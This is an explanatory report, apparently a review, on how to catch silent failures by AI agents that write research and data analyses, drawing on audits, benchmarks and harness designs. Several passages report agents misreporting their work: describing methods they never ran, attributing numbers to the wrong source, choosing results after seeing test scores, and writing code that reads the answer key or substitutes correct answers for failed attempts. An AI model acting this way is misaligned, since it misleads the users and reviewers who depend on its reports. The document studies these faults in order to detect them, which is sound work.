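| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
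| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused accuracy measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Choice made after seeing test scores | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

The auditor does much better with all the files than with the paper alone, but many of its warnings would still be false in practice. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 projects contain a fault. With all the files, the auditor would flag 78 of the faulty projects and 270 sound ones, so about 22% of its warnings would be right. With the paper alone, about 11% would be right. Since 10% of the projects have the fault anyway, a warning based on the paper alone would give the reader almost no information.

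The comparison may understate what paper-only review can detect. Leakage was rare in the systems' own projects, so the researchers inserted it by hand, changing the code and logs. They don't mention changing the papers, and if they didn't, no reader could have found the leakage there. The experiment therefore shows that leakage can be invisible in a paper, but not how often real leakage is. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also an old and fairly weak model, and a better one might notice more.

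Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out a later, broader test in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collecting 800 runs on tasks from seven scientific fields. On 50 runs labelled by experts, a judge given only the transcript found 63.5% of the failure patterns the experts had identified, and a judge that could open all the files and run code found 80.7%. The second judge also had a more detailed procedure to follow, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference. Fei and colleagues note that many failures leave no trace in the report, for example when an agent describes a method that its logs show it never ran.

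### Misattributed numbers

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers written by agents and found that outright invention was rare. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent studies in fields such as quantum computing, materials science and scientific machine learning. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers against detailed lists of integrity checks, and only 21 passed them all.

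Checks that compared a paper's description with the code failed 52% of the time. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. Checks on whether reported numbers had a source in the agent's files failed 38% of the time, but checks for results typed directly into the code failed only 1% of the time. These percentages are shares of the checks, not of all the numbers in the papers. The judge made only about 2.4 number checks per paper, mostly on headline results.

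To find out what was wrong with the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 results from 18 papers by hand. They could not match 53 of these to the right source. Six had no source in the files at all, and the other 47 were misattributed, meaning that the number existed but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. (The researchers deliberately included many numbers that a program had already matched to a source, so 53 out of 211 is not a typical error rate.)

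Suppose the agent in the school example writes that tutored pupils scored 5.5 marks higher when P04 counts as tutored. The correct figure is 6.0, and the 5.5 in the log comes from the analysis that left P04 out. In the real papers, one agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another presented the baseline method's result as that of its own method. A third gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum-computing operation, but the only 1.57 in its files was the time in seconds that a step took.

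A reader of the report can't recognise an unsupported number, because it is usually a plausible size and has the right number of decimal places. Searching the files for it doesn't help much either. In the researchers' two samples, a simple search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers because the same value appeared somewhere in the files.

### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that checks both the value and the context of each number in the paper. It finds the recorded results that round to the same value and compares their labels with the sentence containing the number. The score is s/√(n × t), where n is the number of different words in the sentence, s is how many of them also appear in the label, and t is the number of different words in the sentence and label combined. The program then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values.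 It certifies the original number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every altered value.

In a simplified example, the report gives the "average score" of "tutored pupils", and the matching result is labelled "tutored average score". The label shares three of the sentence's four words, so the match scores 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. If the agent mistakenly gives 32.0, the average for the untutored pupils, the label "untutored average score" still shares two words with the sentence, and the match scores 2/√(4 × 5) = 0.45. The program will then certify the wrong number if no altered value matches anything in the files.

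Mistakes like this were uncommon in the test. The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the human labels confirmed 78 of them. But it failed to certify about half of the properly sourced numbers, so the lack of certification is not evidence that a number is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same candidate sources, recognised 95% of the properly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program.

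The agents differed enormously. The last column of the table covers the 99 papers that the program could process and that contained suitable numbers.

| Agent | Code checks failed | Number checks failed | Numbers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | 8% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 14% | 14% |
| Six others | 56–84% | 39–58% | 8–17% |

The six others include Claude Fable 5 and three open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra's 76% comes from only four papers, but the gap is too large to ignore. Longer runs had more failures, but when Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared runs by the same agent, run length made no clear difference.

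Opus 5.5 did well on the judge's few number checks, but only 14% of its numbers were certified. Perhaps its headline figures are accurate but many of its other numbers are hard to trace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they have not labelled enough of the agent's numbers to test it. If it is correct, a reader who checks two or three prominent results will learn little about the rest of the report.

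### Why consistency is weak evidence

Someone with only the report can still compare the text with the tables and charts. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reveals in *SCIRIGOR*, which covers data analysis instead of machine-learning research. Their 100 tasks come from published articles on subjects such as research funding, misinformation and cancer biology. An agent receives a question and the data, and returns code, numerical results, a chart and a list of claims. The grading software compares each part with the published analysis, accepts approved alternative methods, and checks whether the parts support one another.

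With GPT-5.6 set to do little reasoning, the claims matched the agent's own results 97.9% of the time, but the results matched the scientific target only 47.2% of the time. The two percentages probably cover different sets of runs, because Liu and colleagues say that a failed run scores zero and only 88% of the runs finished, which would make 97.9% impossible across all runs. More reasoning also narrows the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol at a high reasoning setting scored 90.0% and 64.7% on the same two measures.

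A fairer comparison uses only the 718 runs in which the code worked, which came from ten combinations of model and setting. In these runs, the claims agreed with the results 91.8% of the time when the results were right and 91.0% of the time when they were wrong.

Finding that the text agrees with the numbers should barely change a reader's confidence in the results, because the two agreed in 91.8% of the runs with correct results and 91.0% of the runs with incorrect ones. About 50.7% of all these runs had correct results. Among the runs whose claims agreed with their results, the share is (0.507 × 0.918) / (0.507 × 0.918 + 0.493 × 0.910), or 50.9%. Charts are slightly more informative, since they agreed with the results in 97.3% of the correct runs and 82.2% of the incorrect ones. A matching chart therefore raises the share to about 55%.

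This happens because the agent writes its claims from its own results. In the school's silent failure, where P06's absence counts as a score of 0, the table and the text agree because both come from the same faulty data. Almost half of the failed runs in the study first went wrong when the agent selected or transformed the data, before it had any results to describe.

If the text and a table give different numbers for the same quantity, the reader knows that at least one of them is wrong.

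A correct sentence can also rest on a faulty analysis. One task concerns the number of orders that food-delivery workers complete in extreme heat. The data give each estimate x and the limits of its confidence interval on a logarithmic scale, and 100 × (exp(x) − 1) converts them to percentages. The correct result for lunchtime above 40°C is an 18.0% increase, with an interval from 12.6% to 23.6%. An agent could state this correctly but leave the interval unconverted in its results file and chart, with limits of about 0.12 and 0.21. A grader who read only the sentence would give it full marks, but anyone who reused the file would have a meaningless interval.

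No combination of model and setting produced a complete, fully supported chain from data to claims in more than 18% of the tasks. This standard is strict, because one fault breaks the chain. An unusual but sound method could also fail at first, though Liu and colleagues send such cases to experts and add the methods the experts accept.

### What changes when reviewers run the code

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that was meant to make every number traceable from the start. Over twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 autonomous agents, which wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. The agents also kept a ledger of which output file each of 1.92 million numbers in the studies came from. When other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

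The ledger addresses misattribution, but a traceable number can still be meaningless. Some agents hit limits on how often they could call a model, then plotted the thousands of resulting error messages as a "collapse" in that model's ability to improve itself. Each point on such a chart could link correctly to an output file.

A journal founded by one laboratory's agents allows a comparison between reviewers who read only the text and those who used the code. The text-only reviewers' objections hardly separated faulty drafts from corrected ones. These reviewers caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the agents had openly described the limitation in those versions.

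When the text-only reviewers were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that test answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

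A guest editor then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data:

| Reviewers' label | Criticisms tested | Headline conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The reviewers' labels had some value, since half of the major criticisms overturned the conclusion, compared with a fifth of the minor ones. But an author or editor who dealt only with the major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned it. The scripts could also settle only questions that the data can answer, not whether an experiment was worth doing or measured the right thing.

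A reader can detect some errors from the text alone. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. The school's agent would make the same mistake if it counted P04 as untutored, got a p-value of 0.15 and concluded that tutoring doesn't help. In that analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 1.8 to 10.1 marks, so a large benefit is still possible. A reader who knows some statistics could spot the mistake if the report includes the interval.

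### What the agent chose to report

A report can omit the most important result even if every number in it is correct and traceable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests of six models on work that the research group Epoch AI does itself. People graded the output against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

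Some of the tasks described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), such as graphic design, don't resemble data analysis. But almost any analysis involves selecting findings, and a poor selection is hard to detect from the report alone. Suppose the tutored pupils improved only in arithmetic, and the agent reports the small overall gain without mentioning this. A reader who doesn't already know about the arithmetic result has no reason to suspect that it was left out.

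Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This limits how useful an agent is as a reviewer of its own report. If it is asked to compare its first draft with a better alternative, it may keep the draft, and the reader will not see the alternative.

Models may also favour others from the same company, but this is less certain. In the re-analysis of economics and political science papers, Claude was lenient towards an agent running on Claude, but the sample was small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers that GPT-6 Astra had already judged. The table shows the average share of integrity checks that each judge marked as failed.

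| Company behind the agent | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Others, with downloadable weights | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents when leniency is measured in percentage points. But OpenAI's agents had so few failures that their failure rate could not fall by as many points, and it fell by a larger proportion. The differences between companies were not statistically significant, so the data neither establish favouritism nor rule it out. Favouritism by GPT-6 Astra cannot fully explain the lead of OpenAI's agents, because Claude and the number-tracing program, which uses no language model, also ranked them first.

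The choice of judge mattered more for the verdicts on individual papers. Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed six, although each judge was highly consistent when it regraded a paper.

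## Checks built into the workflow

An audit of a finished report can expose a fault, but only after the later steps have built on it. A harness can instead check each step while the agent works, by applying fixed rules, using a second agent or letting a person follow the run.

### What a check is worth

Suppose an analysis has eight steps and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all eight right in 0.97⁸, or about 78%, of runs. If a check after each step catches and repairs four in five mistakes, the chance of a lasting mistake at each step falls from 3% to 0.6%, and all eight steps end up right in 0.994⁸, or about 95%, of runs.

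Real checks vary around that rate. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) tested two automatic checkers on a related task, in which a model turns a written problem into equations for an optimiser. The checkers caught 67% to 95% of mistakes, depending on the type. At those rates, 92% to 99% of eight-step runs would be entirely correct. However, this calculation ignores the harm from false warnings. Up to a quarter of a checker's warnings were false, and an agent can break a correct step by trying to repair it.

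The arithmetic also depends on the checker making different mistakes from the agent. A second independent check, as good as the first, would catch four in five of the remaining mistakes and raise the share of correct runs to 99%. If the second checker is another run of the same model, it may miss the same mistakes as the first, which would leave the share at 95%. If the first checker shares all of the agent's blind spots, it would catch nothing, and the share would stay at 78%.

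*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured this kind of overlap. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered each question eight times, and an automatic checker marked the answers. The checker's mistakes within each group of eight had a correlation ρ of 0.53. Because n correlated cases carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, the eight answers were worth only 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent answers. The correlation was highest where the checker had to interpret the structure of an answer, such as a fraction, and close to zero where it only had to tidy the formatting.

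### Fixed rules

A rule in ordinary code can catch errors that a language model misses. In *DSFlow* (Nie and Chen, 2026), a language model writes a plan that names the type of task, the column to predict, the columns to use and a proposed method. Code confirms that the columns exist and runs a fixed set of diagnostics on the data. It then keeps or replaces the proposed method, runs the analysis and puts the results into a report. The model can't add its own conclusion.

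The published tests cover regression and clustering (sorting rows into groups), not significance tests. In one of them, Nie and Chen added two extreme records to 5,000 housing records and asked what predicts the price. Ordinary regression minimises the squared errors, so a few extreme rows can distort it badly. DSFlow therefore calculates three measures for each row:

| Measure | What it shows | Limit, for n rows and d predictors |
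|---|---|---|
| Cook's distance | How much the model's predictions change without the row | 4/n |
| Leverage | How unusual the row's predictor values are | 2(d + 1)/n |
| Studentized residual | How far the outcome lies from a model fitted without the row, in standard errors | 3 |

A row gets high priority if its Cook's distance is more than ten times the limit, or if all three measures exceed their limits. In the housing data, DSFlow found such rows and switched to Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight. The typical error on houses outside the training data fell from 127,139 to 100,131. Deleting the three most influential rows gave almost the same error, but Huber regression didn't require anyone to decide that those records were wrong.

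Nie and Chen then simulated 80 datasets, half suited to the proposed method and half needing a different one. DSFlow made the expected choice on 77. Always accepting the proposal or always choosing the more elaborate method would each have been right on 40. They had corrected one of the clustering rules before this test, but the final version also chose correctly on 39 of 40 new datasets. However, always choosing the elaborate method gave about the same median accuracy as DSFlow's choices, so the benefit of selective rules in this test was keeping a simple method where one was enough.

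The limits matter a lot. When Nie and Chen lowered all three by a quarter, DSFlow rejected ordinary regression on all 20 datasets where it was suitable. On the school's data, the standard limits would be too lax. Suppose P06's 0 stays in and the rules apply to all 11 pupils. The row's Cook's distance is 0.84, above the limit of 0.36, and its studentized residual is about 11 in size, far above 3. But its leverage is 0.17, below the limit of 0.36, so the row doesn't get high priority. Even if it did, Huber regression would only give the 0 less weight, without revealing that the pupil was absent.

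DSFlow also met all 42 scoring criteria on the housing task and a clustering task, while among three general assistants, Manus 1.6 Lite met 19, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 10 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant 8. This is weak evidence that DSFlow beats a leading agent, because the assistants were light versions from June 2026 and Nie and Chen chose two tasks that require a change of method. A more useful finding is that ChatGPT twice explained correctly why its clustering method was unsuitable and named better ones but didn't run them, a failure that a rule controlling the next step prevents.

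Rules work best when a formula can determine the answer. In *FormaFin* (2026), a small language model translates financial clauses into formulas, and the harness flags any answer that differs from the formula's result. This check caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of wrong answers, depending on the model that gave them. At least 99% of the accepted answers were right, even for a model that answered only 24% of the questions correctly. The catch rate was lowest for the most capable model, which made few mistakes. However, no formula can determine whether P04 counts as tutored.

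### A second analyst

*AIRepr* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checks an analysis by having a second model repeat it. An analyst model describes the steps in a workflow, then writes the code. An inspector model receives the workflow and the location of the data, but not the code, and writes its own program. If the two programs give the same result, the workflow counts as reproducible. If the results differ, the harness can send the analysis back.

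Suppose the school's workflow says to drop the second copy of P11, but the analyst's code keeps it. The analyst reports a difference of 5.3 marks and the inspector gets 6.0, so the error is detected. Now suppose the workflow says to average every score in the file. The analyst's and inspector's programs both include the 0 and give 31.7 for the tutored pupils, so the result is wrong even though it can be reproduced.

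An inspector can also repeat a mistake in the code. The eye study's agent, for example, included the injection count against its plan, and an inspector running on the same model would probably have done the same and confirmed the result.

Zeng and colleagues tested five analyst models and three inspectors on 1,032 tasks. Reproducible answers were right 64.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for answers that ran but weren't reproducible, so reproducibility is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Sending analyses that weren't reproducible back for revision raised accuracy on those tasks by about four percentage points.

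The gap between reproducible and correct was widest on a set of 239 real scientific questions. With feedback from the inspector, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote reproducible workflows for 72% of them, slightly more than two human analysts did (67%). But the human analysts also got 67% of the answers right, while no model got more than 36%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so current agents would probably get more answers right. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the inspector and the model it checks can be wrong in the same way, and better agents wouldn't remove that problem.

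*VADE* (Chen, Lyu et al., 2026) uses a stricter version to create test questions about finance, law, medicine and energy. The second agent receives the evidence and a description of each value it must find, but not the first agent's conclusions, so its analysis can differ from the first in reasoning as well as code. A third agent compares the two analyses item by item. It checks the sources even when the analyses agree, because both may rest on the same false assumption.

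This comparison found a fault in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates. To see what the checks contribute, Chen and colleagues had the same model write 50 finance tasks in one pass without the checks. Sixteen had a faulty reference answer or a question that didn't match it, compared with four of 50 tasks from the full process. A review against the sources found 12 of the 16, and only the second analysis found the other four. The full process also differs from the single pass in many other ways, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the second analysis.

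A second agent can work only with the evidence it receives. In one trial, a task about a bank's community programme passed the check even though its answer key rejected a figure that an official source supported. The second agent had seen only the evidence that the first agent selected.

There is little evidence that using a different model for the second agent helps, though it seems sensible. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) found that fixed rules plus a model checker reduced severe errors by about 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with limits on the agents' permissions alone. One of the agents ran on the same model as its checker, Gemma-4-31B. Replacing that checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed the rate of severe errors by −2.1 points (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 5.9), so the benefit could be large or nonexistent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared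 reviewers from two developers but could not separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

The model's capability appears to matter. Chen and colleagues used a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, to replay 81 steps from the production of one finance task. In the stage that repaired and rechecked the task, seven of the ten original outputs were usable without changes, compared with one of Qwen's. A checker can also fail silently. In one step, Qwen read about 20,000 of a document's 25,000 characters and reported that the text matched the source exactly.

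Only 57 of the original run's 81 outputs were usable as they stood, but the run still produced a sound task because later steps repaired many of the faults. With that many imperfect steps, being able to go back and correct earlier work matters more than a small gain in accuracy at each step.

### A person who can follow and steer

Only the user knows what they meant by "volume" or "tutored", so a rule or a second agent can't check this for them. But a log of code and output is hard to follow while it grows. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface designed to make the analysis easier to follow. One agent divides the analysis into plans, and others carry them out in parallel. Each plan appears on a timeline as a card, which turns into a summary of the findings when the work is done. Lines connect the cards to the data columns they use, and clicking on a finding opens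 the code and output behind it.

The user can pause, rewrite or stop one plan while the others continue. They can also select a finding and tell the agent to pursue it, ignore it or explain it further.

In one case study, an analyst had social media data with an unexplained column called "hot_degree" and wanted to know which other columns were related to it. The agent proposed two plans. He paused both, then stopped the one about yes-or-no and category columns and let the one about numerical columns run. The agent found three related columns, so he added a plan to model "hot_degree" from them. The resulting formula explained about 95% of the variation in "hot_degree". His choices saved time and computing, but he never found out what the stopped plan would have shown.

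Steering can also make a chance pattern look important. In the other case study, an analyst exploring data from a single basketball game directed the agent towards two players who interested him. The agent reported that blocked shots between them were more common in the first period than in the third. When he asked why, it gave an explanation, even though one game contains so few of these blocks that the difference could easily be chance.

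Liu and colleagues also tested AdaLens with 12 students, who spent 15 minutes on set tasks. Nine completed the tasks without extra help. The students gave AdaLens an average of 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, an excellent score. During free exploration, 11 went back to earlier findings and examined the columns or evidence behind them. All 12 thought it would suit long analyses better than a chat window, but they were comparing it with other tools from memory. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether users caught more of the agent's mistakes. Two participants pointed out that steering well meant keeping up with the agent, which takes away some of the benefit of delegating the work.

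### Which faults each check can see

Zhou and colleagues' survey of harnesses sorts automatic checks by how they work. Rules test explicit conditions, so they suit databases better than documents or images. Process scores rate each step as it happens, using a trained model or reviews by other agents. Attribution looks for the step that caused a failure, for example by changing one step at a time and rerunning the rest. Attribution can start only once someone knows the run has failed, so it cannot detect silent failures.

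DSFlow is a system of rules, and AIRepr is closest to review by another agent. The table compares DSFlow, AIRepr and a person using a tool like AdaLens on the faults described in earlier sections.

| Fault | Fixed rules | Second analyst | Person following the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code departs from the plan | Only if a rule covers that departure | Often, unless it makes the same slip | Only by reading the code |
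| Extreme values distort the result | Yes, if they exceed the limits | Only if it tests for them | If a chart or table shows them |
| A score of 0 means "absent" | At most, a warning about an odd value | Only if it opens the note | If they know the data |
| "Volume" could mean dollars or shares | No | Only if it picks the unit itself and picks differently | Yes, if the agent shows the choice |
| The agent reports the best of many results | Yes, if the harness counts every test | Not from the final workflow alone | If discarded results stay visible |

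Zhou and colleagues also describe two problems that let silent failures through even when every part of a harness works. One is that agents lose track of their uncertainty. At the start, the school's agent might estimate a 70% chance that the 0 is a real score. Once it writes code that treats the 0 as a score, the code doesn't record the 30% chance that it isn't, and every later step and check relies on the assumption as if it were certain.

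Agents also guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking, and there is no accepted standard for when they should ask. An agent that asks too rarely builds its analysis on guesses, but too many questions tire the user. DSFlow asked for clarification on all four test prompts that required it, including one that named both "revenue" and "sales" as the column to predict. But a rule could find those conflicts by comparing the request with the column names. The same rule would miss the ambiguity in a question about trading volume, which contains no such conflict.

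### How much to check

Checking every step can take more time than the agent saves. The two human analysts in Zeng and colleagues' study took about 240 hours to answer the 239 scientific questions, or about an hour per question. If each step took ten minutes to review, reviewing an eight-step analysis would take 80 minutes, longer than doing the work by hand. Wu and colleagues gave the same warning about reading the eye study's code line by line.

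This is a reason to inspect only a few decisive points. Zeng and colleagues propose that people judge the workflow and leave the code to the inspector, and JFC, the physics system, requires a person's approval only once. Whether so few inspections are enough depends on how the mistakes are distributed. The table shows the share of runs in which all eight steps are right, using the check described earlier, which repairs four mistakes in five.

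| Where mistakes occur | No checks | Two steps checked | All eight checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly: every step right 97% of the time | 78% | 82% | 95% |
| Concentrated: two steps right 90% of the time, six right 99.5% | 79% | 93% | 95% |

Two checks work nearly as well as eight when mistakes are concentrated and the reviewer knows where, but they achieve little when mistakes are spread evenly.

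Some evidence suggests that agents' errors are concentrated in certain steps. Many SCIRIGOR failures, for example, began with selecting or transforming the data. At Thumbtack, Kolli and colleagues found that all 30 finance answers from their more capable agent looked complete, but the logs showed that it had used a non-standard source table in 15 and skipped a required breakdown in 27. Two quick checks would have exposed these faults without anyone reading the rest of the log. But the checks were possible only because an expert had already written down which table and breakdown each question needed.

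Simon Couch and Sara Altman of Posit, which makes data-analysis software, make the opposing case in the summary of a 2026 conference talk. They argue that analysis requires a willingness to pause and question conclusions, while the leading models tend towards finishing the task. That tendency suits programming better, because tests often show whether code works.

They point out a real weakness in planned checkpoints. The most important decision may come at a point nobody expected, such as when the lowest test score turns out to be 0. A person who approves the plan and reads the final report will miss it if the agent doesn't stop to ask. But the eye study's agent did run diagnostic tests once the researchers asked, so clearer instructions can get an agent to question some of its results without a person reviewing every step.

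Couch and Altman don't recommend reviewing everything either. Posit's own agent gives shorter answers and asks more questions while a user is exploring data, and works more independently on coding tasks with a clear goal. Their summary reports no measurements of how well this works or how much time it takes.

Automatic checks shift much of the work from people to computers. Chen and colleagues used 34% of their computing, measured by the amount of text the models processed, to build and verify the reference analyses and repair the tasks, and 28% to find and screen candidates. The computing spent on checks and repairs was worthwhile, since more than three quarters of the finished tasks had needed at least one repair.

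A harness could also save people's time by pausing when something looks odd rather than at fixed points. A rule that paused the run whenever one value lay far from all the others would have caught P06's 0, and a teacher could have explained it in seconds. The same rule would pause for every extreme value that is correct, and a user who has approved 20 of those may approve the next one without checking it.
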